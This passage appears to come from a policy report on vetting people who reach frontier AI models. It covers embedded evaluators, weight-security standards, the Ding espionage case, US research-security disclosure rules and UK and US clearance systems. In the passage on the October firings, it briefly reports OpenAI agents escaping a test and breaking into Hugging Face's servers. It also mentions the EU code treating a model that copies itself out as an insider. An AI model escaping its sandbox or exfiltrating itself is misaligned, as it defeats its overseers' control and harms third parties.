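| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | None reported | Whether OpenAI has the same right of approval as over Transluce's staff |
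| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | OpenAI approves each person and may screen them | Records searched, grounds for refusal |

OpenAI has an interest in deciding who enters its offices, but a company that approves its own assessors could also use a security review to keep out a persistent critic. An outsider would struggle to distinguish this from a genuine security decision. Transluce has some protection because it can take disagreements about the conditions of its work to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce has also promised to report which requests for access OpenAI declined. If it also promised to report how many of its staff OpenAI rejected, without naming them, misuse of the approval right would be easier to spot.

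Passing the screening does not free an evaluator to publish everything they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic evidently trusted the six people enough to show them the material, but more vetting of the six would not have removed the need for redactions, because these protected the material from the report's readers.

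### What the written standards ask for

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, has shaped much of the later discussion. It lists 38 ways to attack a developer and steal its weights, some of which work through people, including bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. It also sets out five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger attacker than the one before. The third level is the first to cover insiders, alongside organised cybercriminals, and the top two are meant to withstand operations by the most capable states.

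The report's main recommendations include that developers reduce the number of people with access to the weights and set up an insider-threat programme, which typically combines vetting with staff training, monitoring of unusual activity and a way for colleagues to report concerns. Reducing access is probably the better measure. Under the independence assumption used earlier for LLaMA, halving the number of people with access roughly halves the chance of a leak when that chance is small. A background check would have to screen out half of all would-be thieves to have the same effect. Reducing access also intrudes on no one's privacy, although each outside researcher a developer admits raises the number again.

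The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) turned some of this into a commitment for companies that sign it, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its security measures against insiders include:

- background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control such access;
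- training staff to recognise and report insider threats;
- sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, around models, because the code also treats a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider;
- checks on training data for signs of tampering.

A signatory may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective. The code leaves the depth of the background check to the company, so a county court search and a month-long investigation could both qualify. It is also unclear whether the code covers embedded evaluators. Transluce's staff are not OpenAI's employees, and it seems hard to call them contractors because they accept no payment from OpenAI. The risk depends on what a person can access, so it would make more sense to apply the measure to anyone with the relevant access, whoever pays them.

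Developers have been quicker to check backgrounds than to promise protection against determined insiders. When Anthropic activated its stricter ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard was meant to stop. In December 2026 EconoTimes relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems were highly vulnerable to hackers working for states. If that is right, a hostile government may be able to steal model weights without recruiting an evaluator, and stricter screening of outside researchers would do little to prevent the theft.

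### Linwei Ding and the limits of checks at entry

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to US prosecutors, he began copying confidential files in May 2022 and within a year had uploaded more than 1,000 of them to a personal account. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software in the data centres where Google trains AI models. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

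Any check Google ran in 2019 took place about three years before the first theft. Prosecutors described no earlier crime that a search of court records could have found. The events that might have given him away came later. Within weeks of the first uploads, a Chinese technology company offered him a job as chief technology officer, and by May 2023 he had founded his own AI company in China. He did not tell Google about the offer or his company.

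Google's technical controls also missed the copying. Ding pasted material from source files into the Notes application on his Google laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which hid where the text had come from. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building in the United States so that he appeared to be working there. Google noticed an upload in December 2023, about 19 months after the first. Ding told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google cut off his access at the end of that month, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company.

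The Ding case is a strong argument for checks that continue after hiring. A rule requiring staff to declare outside work would not have stopped Ding from lying, but it would have given Google grounds to act as soon as it discovered either job. Closer monitoring of bulk copying might have caught him in 2022. One case cannot show how many would-be thieves pre-hire checks have turned away, because those people never come to trial.

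A background check loses less of its value during a six-week evaluation than during years of employment, because the evaluator has little time to change allegiance. However, the developer barely knows the evaluator. Ding's managers had years to notice that something was wrong, while a visitor's host may have only a few meetings. For short stays, it therefore seems reasonable to focus on a fresh check and a good conversation with the visitor's employer, and otherwise to rely on controlled equipment and premises. If a researcher returns for further projects, the check from the first visit becomes outdated, just as it would for an employee.

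### When leak prevention falls on critics

The controls that might have caught Ding can also be used against people who pass on information for safety reasons. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company accused them of sharing confidential company information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal.

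The three safety researchers OpenAI fired were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what they had shared. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him it had fired him for the way he did so. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in July, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

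Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged others from speaking freely.

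The public record is not enough to determine who is right. Someone with a good motive can still break a legitimate rule, for instance by sending an evaluator technical details it did not need. A company can also enforce a broad rule selectively against people who embarrass it. In either case, the employer wrote the policy, ran the investigation and decided the penalty.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, argues in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews with staff help embedded evaluators find their blind spots. Under Apollo's terms, if an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx also says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that assessors may ask to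 speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Apollo also faces limits on using what employees say. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing rumours, but employees who report a problem have to expect that OpenAI will learn what was reported and perhaps guess who reported it. After the October dismissals, some may choose not to report problems.

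Developers could reduce this problem without abandoning confidentiality. They could state in writing which subjects staff may discuss with an invited evaluator, and promise not to punish anyone who keeps to them. Someone outside the management chain could decide whether a disputed disclosure broke the rules. OpenAI already lets Transluce take complaints to the Safety and Security Committee, and could let employees who speak to evaluators do the same.

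## Disclosure of foreign and financial ties

Linwei Ding hid a Chinese job offer and his own company from Google, and a search of court records would have found neither. Organisations usually try to learn about such ties by asking researchers to list their appointments, funding, contracts and financial interests, and to sign the list. A reviewer then compares the list with other records. The organisation may treat an omission as a warning sign, and in some cases a prosecutor may treat it as a crime.

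The US government has required scientists to disclose their foreign and financial ties on a large scale, and its experience is the best evidence of what disclosure achieves and what its drawbacks are. AI evaluators have more recently begun publishing rules about their own money and relationships, mostly for a different reason.

### How reviewers find an omission

Scientists' ties can often be found in public records, such as the institutions and funders listed in papers, the owners listed on patents, and university staff pages. A reviewer at a US funding agency might notice that a biologist's paper acknowledges a Chinese funder that her grant application does not mention. The US agency then usually asks her university about it, and the university asks her. The explanation may be a forgotten honorary post, a co-author's grant, or a second full-time job.

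Investigators like disclosure rules because a false statement is much easier to prove than espionage. But they can catch an omission by checking the form against records only if the tie was recorded somewhere. Someone whom a foreign intelligence service pays in cash will leave the payment off the form, and it won't appear in any database.

Honest mistakes also make an omission weaker evidence of a hostile tie. Suppose that one researcher in 1,000 conceals a hostile tie, and that 5% of the others leave something off the form by accident. Among 100,000 researchers, reviewers would find omissions by 100 hostile people and about 5,000 honest ones, so only about 2% of the people with omissions would be hiding a hostile tie. These numbers are invented, but hostile ties are probably rare and the forms are complicated, so an omission justifies asking the researcher about it but not much more. Clearer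 forms would reduce accidental omissions, which would make the remaining ones stronger evidence of concealment.

### The US rules in late 2026

National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) is the basis of current policy. President Trump signed it in January 2021, and it grew out of a White House committee's work on foreign interference in research, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU). It required federal agencies to standardise what they ask the scientists they fund to disclose. A defence law passed the same month lets agencies reject an application, suspend a grant or bar a scientist from funding if the scientist knowingly fails to disclose required information. These rules apply to federal research funding, so they would cover an AI safety researcher with a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), but not a privately funded evaluator visiting OpenAI.

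Agencies once used their own forms, which differed enough to confuse applicants. According to a table by COGR, an association of research universities, the government published two common forms in November 2023, and the White House science office told agencies in February 2024 to adopt them unless they had an approved exception. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research, switched to the common forms in January 2026.

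One form is a biographical sketch that lists every academic or professional appointment, at home or abroad, including unpaid and honorary ones. The other covers current and pending support, meaning all the resources a scientist has or expects for research, including foreign grants, a laboratory abroad, and students or equipment that someone else pays for. The scientist also states how many months a year each project takes. Agencies originally collected this information to avoid paying twice for the same work or funding someone with no time to do it, and they still use it for that.

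The scientist then certifies that the forms are accurate and that they do not belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 created this category and barred members of such programmes from federally funded projects. A programme falls under the ban if it offers something of value, has a sponsor of the wrong kind, and attaches at least one objectionable condition. The sponsor must be linked to a country of concern (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) or appear on a US government list of institutions and programmes. The conditions include:

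- handing over intellectual property or unpublished data without permission;
- recruiting other researchers into the programme;
- hiding the arrangement from the scientist's employer or funder;
- signing a contract that the scientist cannot leave except in extraordinary circumstances;
- doing work that duplicates a US-funded project.

The Act generally allows scientists to publish, attend conferences and take part in open exchanges with Chinese colleagues, unless a listed institution or programme organises or pays for the activity. Each year, universities must report to the NSF any gifts and contracts of $50,000 or more from countries of concern.

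Agencies have been adding training requirements. Since 5 August 2026, NASA (2026) has required everyone its rules cover on a grant proposal to attest that they completed research security training before the proposal was submitted.

Funding agencies now grade the ties that scientists disclose. In 2023 the Department of Defense introduced a decision matrix that covers talent programmes, foreign funding, patents, and links to organisations on US government lists. Outcomes range from no action to refusal, with suggested, recommended or required mitigation in between. As mitigation, a scientist might give up a foreign post, report more often, or leave the project while the rest of the team continues. In 2024 the NSF announced a similar review, which it planned to try first on quantum research. The review covers active appointments, undisclosed ties, and whether the work has foreseeable national-security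 uses.

The last question is the most worth adopting for AI, because the same tie matters more when a researcher can copy model weights than when they can only send prompts. Grading also gives scientists a reason to be honest. If every foreign tie led to refusal, scientists who disclosed their ties would be refused, while those who hid them might be approved.

### The China Initiative

The rules took this shape partly in response to a campaign of prosecutions. The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage, and brought a growing number of cases against academics for failing to disclose Chinese ties. The department never published a full list of cases. MIT Technology Review built its own database for *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (2021) and found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Only 19 of the cases included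 charges under the Economic Espionage Act, while 23 concerned research integrity, mostly disclosure. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial by then. That figure understates the department's success in court, because some cases were still pending and some defendants, including accused hackers, were in China and out of reach. The disclosure cases are a better test of whether disclosure works as a check, and their results were mixed.

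Prosecutors won some of the cases over undisclosed foreign ties. Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatologist at Ohio State University, pleaded guilty to lying on applications for about $4.1 million in NIH grants and received 37 months in prison. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, told investigators that he had never taken part in the Thousand Talents Program, a Chinese recruitment scheme, though he had signed a contract that offered up to $50,000 a month. A jury convicted him in December 2021 of making false statements and of tax and bank-reporting offences.

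Other cases failed over what the forms required. Prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022, after Energy Department officials indicated that he had not been required to disclose the ties. After a jury failed to agree on a verdict in the case of Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, a judge acquitted him, finding no adequate evidence that he had meant to defraud NASA. The trial judge threw out three of the four convictions of Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas, the first academic charged under the Initiative. In July 2024 an appeals court overturned the fourth, ruling that his omission of a Chinese post was not material because no funding decision had depended on it.

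The Tao ruling shows the difference between breaking the rules and committing a crime. A false-statement conviction requires that the person lied knowingly and that the lie could have influenced a government decision, while an employer or agency can act on much less.

The Justice Department ended the Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said a review had found no racial bias in the decisions to prosecute, but he accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a perception of bias. He promised closer supervision of grant-fraud cases. Economic espionage prosecutions continued, including the one against Ding.

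### The NIH investigations

NIH's inquiries attracted less attention than the trials but ended more careers. Starting in 2018, NIH wrote to universities about scientists it suspected of hiding foreign support or breaching peer-review confidentiality. *Science* reported in March 2023 that NIH had raised concerns about 246 scientists and 103 of them had lost their jobs. NIH barred more than a fifth of the 246 from applying for new grants for up to four years. About 81% of the 246 identified as Asian, and 91% of the collaborations under scrutiny were with China.

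The universities made the employment decisions, but under heavy pressure from NIH, which could demand its money back or withhold future grants. A university with hundreds of other NIH projects had little reason to defend one professor. The scientists had no public trial at which to contest the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 103 had done something serious.

Many of the omissions were substantial. In June 2020, Michael Lauer, who ran NIH's external grants, gave a breakdown of the first 189 cases. About 70% of the scientists had not disclosed a foreign grant, and 54% had not disclosed taking part in a foreign talent programme. Either would be hard to forget, but a scientist could more easily misjudge whether an agency expects it to be disclosed.

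### What scientists of Chinese descent reported

Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts at US universities for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023). The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022, during the last months of the Initiative and the weeks after it ended.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher in the US | 72% |
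| Had thought about leaving the US | 61% |
| Wanted to avoid applying for federal grants (among those who had held one) | 45% |
| Felt fearful of conducting research | 42% |
| Felt unwelcome in the US | 35% |

The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group formed in response to the prosecutions, helped to run the survey. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower, and those who think about leaving may not leave. Xie and colleagues also tracked moves, using the affiliations on more than 200 million papers, and found a steady rise in scientists of Chinese origin returning to China. Chinese universities were improving and paying well over the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the rise the Initiative caused.

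Even if the true level of fear was half what the survey found, more than a fifth of these former grant holders would have wanted to avoid federal money. Researchers who give up federal grants are no longer bound by the disclosure rules attached to them, which defeats the purpose of the rules. The survey was conducted before the common forms were introduced, and it probably measured reactions to arrests and investigations more than to paperwork.

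AI research has a lot to lose from a similar reaction. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated in its *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* that 38% of top-tier AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. An AI company that treated Chinese ties as disqualifying would turn away a large part of the field.

### The case for the rules

Defenders of disclosure rules point to the contracts used by Chinese talent programmes. A US Senate subcommittee led by Rob Portman and Tom Carper studied these programmes in 2019 and described agreements that bound American-based scientists to secrecy or gave Chinese institutions rights to their work. In one case, a programme member took more than 30,000 files from a national laboratory before leaving for China. A scientist who signs such a contract makes promises that conflict with those made to the American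 funder, and the funder cannot protect itself if it does not know about the contract.

They also argue that disclosure is milder than the alternatives, which might be to bar foreign nationals from research or to classify much more of it. In 2019 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, wrote *Fundamental Research Security* for the NSF. It recommended keeping fundamental research open and treating failures to disclose as a matter of research integrity, with the same expectations for everyone, whatever their nationality.

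The disclosure forms seem neutral, since they ask every applicant the same questions, but enforcement has been less so. Nobody has published a comparison of how often US agencies pursue scientists who hide British or German funding and those who hide Chinese funding. Agencies that look mainly for Chinese ties will also find more of them. Defenders of the enforcement can reply that China ran the largest programmes and wrote the most troubling contracts. Neither side can show how much theft the rules have prevented.

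The record supports asking researchers about their ties more clearly than it supports prosecuting them for omissions. The forms are now clear on much of what was ambiguous when Chen and Hu filled in theirs, and under government guidance, agencies should let scientists correct mistakes. An AI company could adopt both practices with little effort by listing exactly which ties it wants to know about and letting applicants amend their disclosures without penalty before anyone accuses them of lying.

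### Who pays the evaluators

The worry about AI evaluators is usually that one who depends on a developer, or hopes to work there, will go easy on its models. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally.

Anthropic has had trouble meeting this standard. In September 2026 it said that it would pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also has other reasons to keep Anthropic happy, since the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 under which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude with clients.

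An open letter published the day before that report, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), seems to rule this out. More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders have signed it. The letter would bar evaluators that AI companies own or govern, that have other significant business with those companies, or that accept payment contingent on their findings. It also calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. The Forum is a network of evaluation organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Its members therefore have a commercial interest in rules that exclude consulting firms, though the rules may still be good.

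The nonprofit evaluators have chosen quite different ways to pay for themselves.

METR has the strictest policy. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by employees of the leading ones or at their direction. However, it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies it studies. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so losing a developer's goodwill would probably not threaten its finances.

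Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows money from developers and their staff but requires Transluce to publish the proportions. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It took nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI after receiving about a third of its 2025 revenue from employees of OpenAI's main competitor. Readers can take that into account because Transluce published the figure. The policy counts only people who were employees when they gave, so the figure would not include a donation from someone who had just left Anthropic.

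Apollo Research's approach is closer to a financial auditor's. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and any payment that depends on the outcome. The argument for charging is that evaluation needs a steady income to become a mature industry. However, a ban on outcome-based payment doesn't stop a client that dislikes a report from hiring another evaluator next time.

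| | Money from AI companies | Donations from their employees | Staff with a personal stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None, apart from free model access | Refused from the leading companies | Conflicts reduced where possible, the rest disclosed |
| Transluce | Allowed if disclosed; none in 2025 | 38% of 2025 revenue | Recused if they or a spouse or dependent have a significant stake |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees; no grants or investments from companies it evaluates | Not covered in its published norms | Recused if they have a financial interest |

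### Recent jobs and future ones

The Forum's earlier standard, AEF-1 (December 2025), includes a checklist that evaluators fill in for each evaluation. On one item, they answer whether any staff on the evaluation simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that an evaluator who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals commonly look further back; the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), for instance, asks about the previous 48 months.

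One of Bak-Coleman's examples is an evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic who was in talks with the company about a job. The checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosures section of METR's own assessment, so METR had apparently told readers about the talks outside the checklist. Another example is Tom Cunningham, who moved from OpenAI to METR and contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman found no mention of Cunningham's recent employment at OpenAI in that report's checklist.

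A ban on recent employees would exclude many qualified researchers, because few people understand how a frontier laboratory works without having worked in one. Asking about employment in the past four years and about current job negotiations would add two lines to a form. People negotiating for a job at the company should probably also stay off its evaluation until the negotiations end, since they have an obvious incentive to favor the company and the wait would be short.

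Bak-Coleman's broader complaint is harder to fix with a disclosure form. His earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traced how investors in AI companies fund charities, which fund evaluators, whose staff move between all three. He holds the evaluators to METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He does not show that these ties made any finding wrong. But independence depends partly on whether people who distrust the companies will believe the result, and shared donors may be enough to make them doubt it.

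### One form for two purposes

A developer may ask a visiting researcher about outside interests to find out whether the person could pass secrets to someone else, while the public wants to know about them to judge whether to believe what the person writes. Organisations often cover both concerns on the same form, but the US government mostly keeps them separate. COGR's *Quick Reference Table of Current & Upcoming Federal Research Security Requirements* (2025) lists disclosures of appointments and support separately from financial conflicts of interest, which have long had their own rules to protect research from bias.

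A researcher can pose little security risk but have a conflict of interest, or the reverse. An evaluator who holds a lot of OpenAI shares has a strong reason to protect OpenAI's secrets but is poorly placed to judge its models. A researcher's honorary post at a university in Beijing may warrant some questions before she handles weights, and could justify a refusal if the work needs a security clearance, but it is little indication of whether her measurements of an American model are correct.

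Some ties raise concerns about both confidentiality and bias. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns the stake, OpenAI may reasonably ask whether its technical details could reach a rival, and readers may ask whether Goodfire has a motive to be harsh on OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

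OpenAI reviews Transluce's embedded staff to judge both whether they might leak its secrets and whether they are too friendly to OpenAI. It is the right party to make the first judgment but poorly placed to make the second.

Two forms would work better than one. The first would cover foreign appointments, outside contracts and ties to competitors, and would go in confidence to a small security team at the developer. If something worried the team, it could narrow the researcher's access or have them work only on supervised equipment. The second would cover shares, donations, recent employers and talks about future jobs. The evaluator's organisation would collect it, and would recuse people or publish the ties alongside the findings. Publishing the first form could expose a researcher's relatives abroad to pressure, but the second is meant to help readers judge the findings, which they couldn't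 do if it stayed confidential.

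## How governments grade their vetting

A company can check researchers' answers about their foreign ties only against records it is allowed to see. A government can also search police and security service records and interview a person's friends. These checks are slow and intrusive, so Britain and the United States reserve the deepest ones for jobs in which a disloyal or careless person could do the most damage.

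### The British ladder

Britain sorts government information into three classes by the harm a leak would cause. According to the Institute for Government's *Government security vetting*, a leak of OFFICIAL information would do no more than moderate damage, while a leak of SECRET information could threaten someone's life or the country's security. A leak of TOP SECRET information could cause deaths or gravely damage the armed forces.

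The department responsible for a post decides which level of vetting the post needs. The table follows the UK government's *National security vetting*, except for the residence periods, which are those departments commonly quote to applicants.

| Level | Checks | Usual UK residence | Interview | What it permits | Formal review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | No fixed period, but long stays abroad need explaining | No | OFFICIAL material; exceptionally, supervised access to SECRET | No standard interval |
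| Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) | BPSS, a security questionnaire, the employer's files, spent convictions, Security Service (MI5) records | 3 years | Only if concerns remain or MI5 recommends it | Unescorted entry to sites at risk of attack, work near public figures at risk, information useful to terrorists | Within 10 years; 5 for some contractors |
| Security Check (SC) | CTC checks plus credit and financial history | 5 years | Exceptionally | Long-term, uncontrolled access to SECRET; occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | Within 10 years; 7 for some contractors |
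| Developed Vetting (DV) | SC checks plus a full review of finances and inquiries with referees | 10 years | Always | Frequent, uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET | Within 7 years |

Employers carry out the UK's Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) check, which is not formally a clearance and resembles the commercial background checks that AI companies already buy. From the Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) upwards, UK Security Vetting (UKSV), a unit of the Cabinet Office, does most of the vetting. CTC is the lowest level that includes a check of MI5's records, which may cover people with no criminal convictions.

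SC adds a check of the applicant's finances, but many people pass it without meeting a vetting officer. For DV, a trained officer questions the applicant at length about matters such as relationships and drug use, examines the income, debts and assets of the applicant and any partner, and interviews people who know the applicant well. DV can take more than six months.

An Enhanced Security Check (eSC) is a level between SC and DV. It includes the long interview and the financial review, and adds a questionnaire about internet use, but it doesn't normally involve interviewing referees. The government reserves it for particular posts, including some with a high level of access to specified information systems. An engineer who administers the servers that store a company's model weights has a rather similar job.

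The residence periods exist because British records contain little about someone who has lived elsewhere. They are a rough test of whether vetting can work, not of loyalty, and departments can make exceptions. They are still a heavy burden for a field that recruits worldwide.

The officer rates the overall concern as low, moderate or high, without relying on a fixed score, then recommends approval, approval with risk management, or refusal. Departments have had some discretion to approve a person whom UKSV advised them to refuse. The UK government's *Publication regarding events surrounding the granting of Developed Vetting to Peter Mandelson* (2026) shows that the Foreign Office did so for Mandelson, whom the prime minister had chosen as ambassador to Washington. The prime minister learned only in April 2026 that a department could overrule UKSV. *‘Unacceptable’ to overrule Mandelson vetting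 recommendation* (Hughes, Corbett and Cahill, 2026) reports that ministers then changed the rules so that the Foreign Office could not do this again. Ministers also commissioned a review of the whole system.

### The American tiers

In American vetting, investigators collect facts about a person, and an adjudicator then decides whether those facts make the person eligible. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of this work, and reports that it makes 85% of national security clearance decisions (DCSA, 2025).

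For years, the US government had five tiers of investigation. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018, merges them into three. The Interior Business Center's *Three Tier Investigative Model* shows which tier each clearance falls under. The Energy Department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has its own clearances, L and Q.

| Clearance | What it permits | Old tier | New tier | Routine interview under the old tiers |
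|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Information whose release could cause serious damage to national security | 3 | Moderate | No, unless something needs explaining |
| L | Secret information in general, and the least sensitive class of nuclear weapons data | 3 | Moderate | No, unless something needs explaining |
| Top Secret | Information whose release could cause exceptionally grave damage | 5 | High | Yes, with the applicant and people who know them |
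| Q | Top Secret information, and more sensitive nuclear weapons data | 5 | High | Yes, with the applicant and people who know them |

The Low tier covers ordinary posts with little potential for harm. Moderate and High also cover "public trust" posts, whose holders see no state secrets but could do a lot of damage in other ways, such as by misusing sensitive personal data. So someone in a high-risk public trust post gets the same tier of investigation as someone applying for Top Secret.

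Unlike Britain, the United States has no general minimum period of residence, though years abroad make an investigation harder. But only US citizens can hold a clearance, with rare, limited exceptions.

The change of tiers is still under way. In April 2026 the FBI became the first agency approved to run investigations under the new standards, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform. All other agencies are due to follow by the end of September 2027. The council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026) says agencies can already automate decisions where an investigation found no issues or only low-risk ones, including at Tier 3.

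### Continuous vetting

Clearance holders used to face a new investigation every five to ten years. If someone ran up gambling debts in the second year, the government might not find out until the fifth. Continuous vetting replaces these reinvestigations with automated checks that continue for as long as someone holds a clearance. DCSA stopped offering the reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026.

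A computer system checks criminal, financial, terrorism and public records for information about each enrolled person. When it finds a possible match, such as an arrest, staff confirm that the record belongs to the right person and that it matters. They may then ask for an explanation or open an investigation, and an adjudicator may reconsider the clearance. Clearance holders must also report certain events, including foreign travel and close contacts with foreigners.

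National security staff are already enrolled in continuous vetting, but the Performance Accountability Council rates its progress on managing risk as "poor" because planned improvements to the system are late. DCSA's open cases rose from about 101,000 to 121,000 in the spring of 2026, partly because investigators had to follow up on alerts.

Continuous vetting can find only what is recorded in the databases it checks. It would probably flag a clearance holder who was arrested or stopped paying a mortgage, but it would not have found the job offer that Linwei Ding hid from Google unless one of those databases had recorded it.

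### One applicant and thirteen guidelines

Adjudicators across the US government apply the same criteria, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in the role of Security Executive Agent. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD 4, contain 13 guidelines:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference (A to C);
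- sexual behaviour, personal conduct and finances (D to F);
- alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions (G to I);
- criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology (J to M).

Each guideline states a concern, then lists facts that might disqualify someone and facts that might reduce the concern. The adjudicator weighs everything together, good and bad, which SEAD 4 calls the whole-person concept.

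Vera, an invented applicant, was born in Chicago to Russian emigrants and holds US and Russian citizenship. She talks on the phone every week with her aunt, who teaches at a state university in St Petersburg. Vera owes $80,000 in student loans. She missed five months of payments after a start-up laid her off, but has kept to a repayment plan for two years. A defence contractor now wants her to test AI models on a project that requires Top Secret clearance.

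Vera fills in a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and debts. An investigator checks her answers against records and interviews her, her colleagues and her friends. The file then goes to an adjudicator.

Vera's debt is the easier issue. Guideline F covers people who can't or won't pay what they owe, since money trouble may show poor judgement or tempt someone into crime. How a borrower has dealt with a student loan matters much more than its size. Vera missed payments, but she lost her job through no fault of her own, acted responsibly afterwards and is keeping to her repayment plan, all of which count in her favour under the guideline.

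Her second citizenship does not by itself disqualify her, and Guideline C makes allowance for people who got it through their parents. Failing to report a Russian passport would be more serious.

Vera's aunt is harder to assess. Under Guideline B, the adjudicator has to decide whether the relationship creates a heightened risk that someone could pressure or manipulate Vera. The adjudicator considers the aunt's country, including whether it is known to target Americans for secrets. Weekly calls are too frequent to dismiss as casual contact. In Vera's favor, the aunt's only government role is her teaching post, and Vera's parents, friends and career are all in the United States. The adjudicator may conclude that Vera would put American interests first if they ever conflicted with her loyalty to her aunt.

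Then the adjudicator considers the facts together. A foreign intelligence service might offer to clear Vera's loans, so her debts make the tie to Russia somewhat more worrying, though her record of repayment makes it less so. The adjudicator also considers how old she was when a problem occurred, how recent it is and how likely it is to recur. The adjudicator can then approve her, approve her with a warning or with conditions, or refuse her.

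Two reasonable adjudicators could disagree about Vera, but under the rules any doubt "shall be resolved in favor of the national security". The government can therefore deny her clearance without showing that she is dangerous. If her aunt lived in Toronto, Vera would probably be cleared without difficulty.

Leaving the aunt off the form would be Vera's worst option. Under Guideline E, refusing to give full and truthful answers normally leads to denial of clearance, even if the truth would have been acceptable. If she did omit the aunt, she could repair the damage by correcting the form promptly, before anyone confronted her.

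Vetting officers in Britain would ask much the same things. The Ministry of Defence Police's *UK Security Vetting (UKSV)* tells applicants that there are no right or wrong answers. It says officers want to understand a person's ties to countries with which Britain has difficult relations, and whether the person's spending is sustainable.

### How the two systems are built

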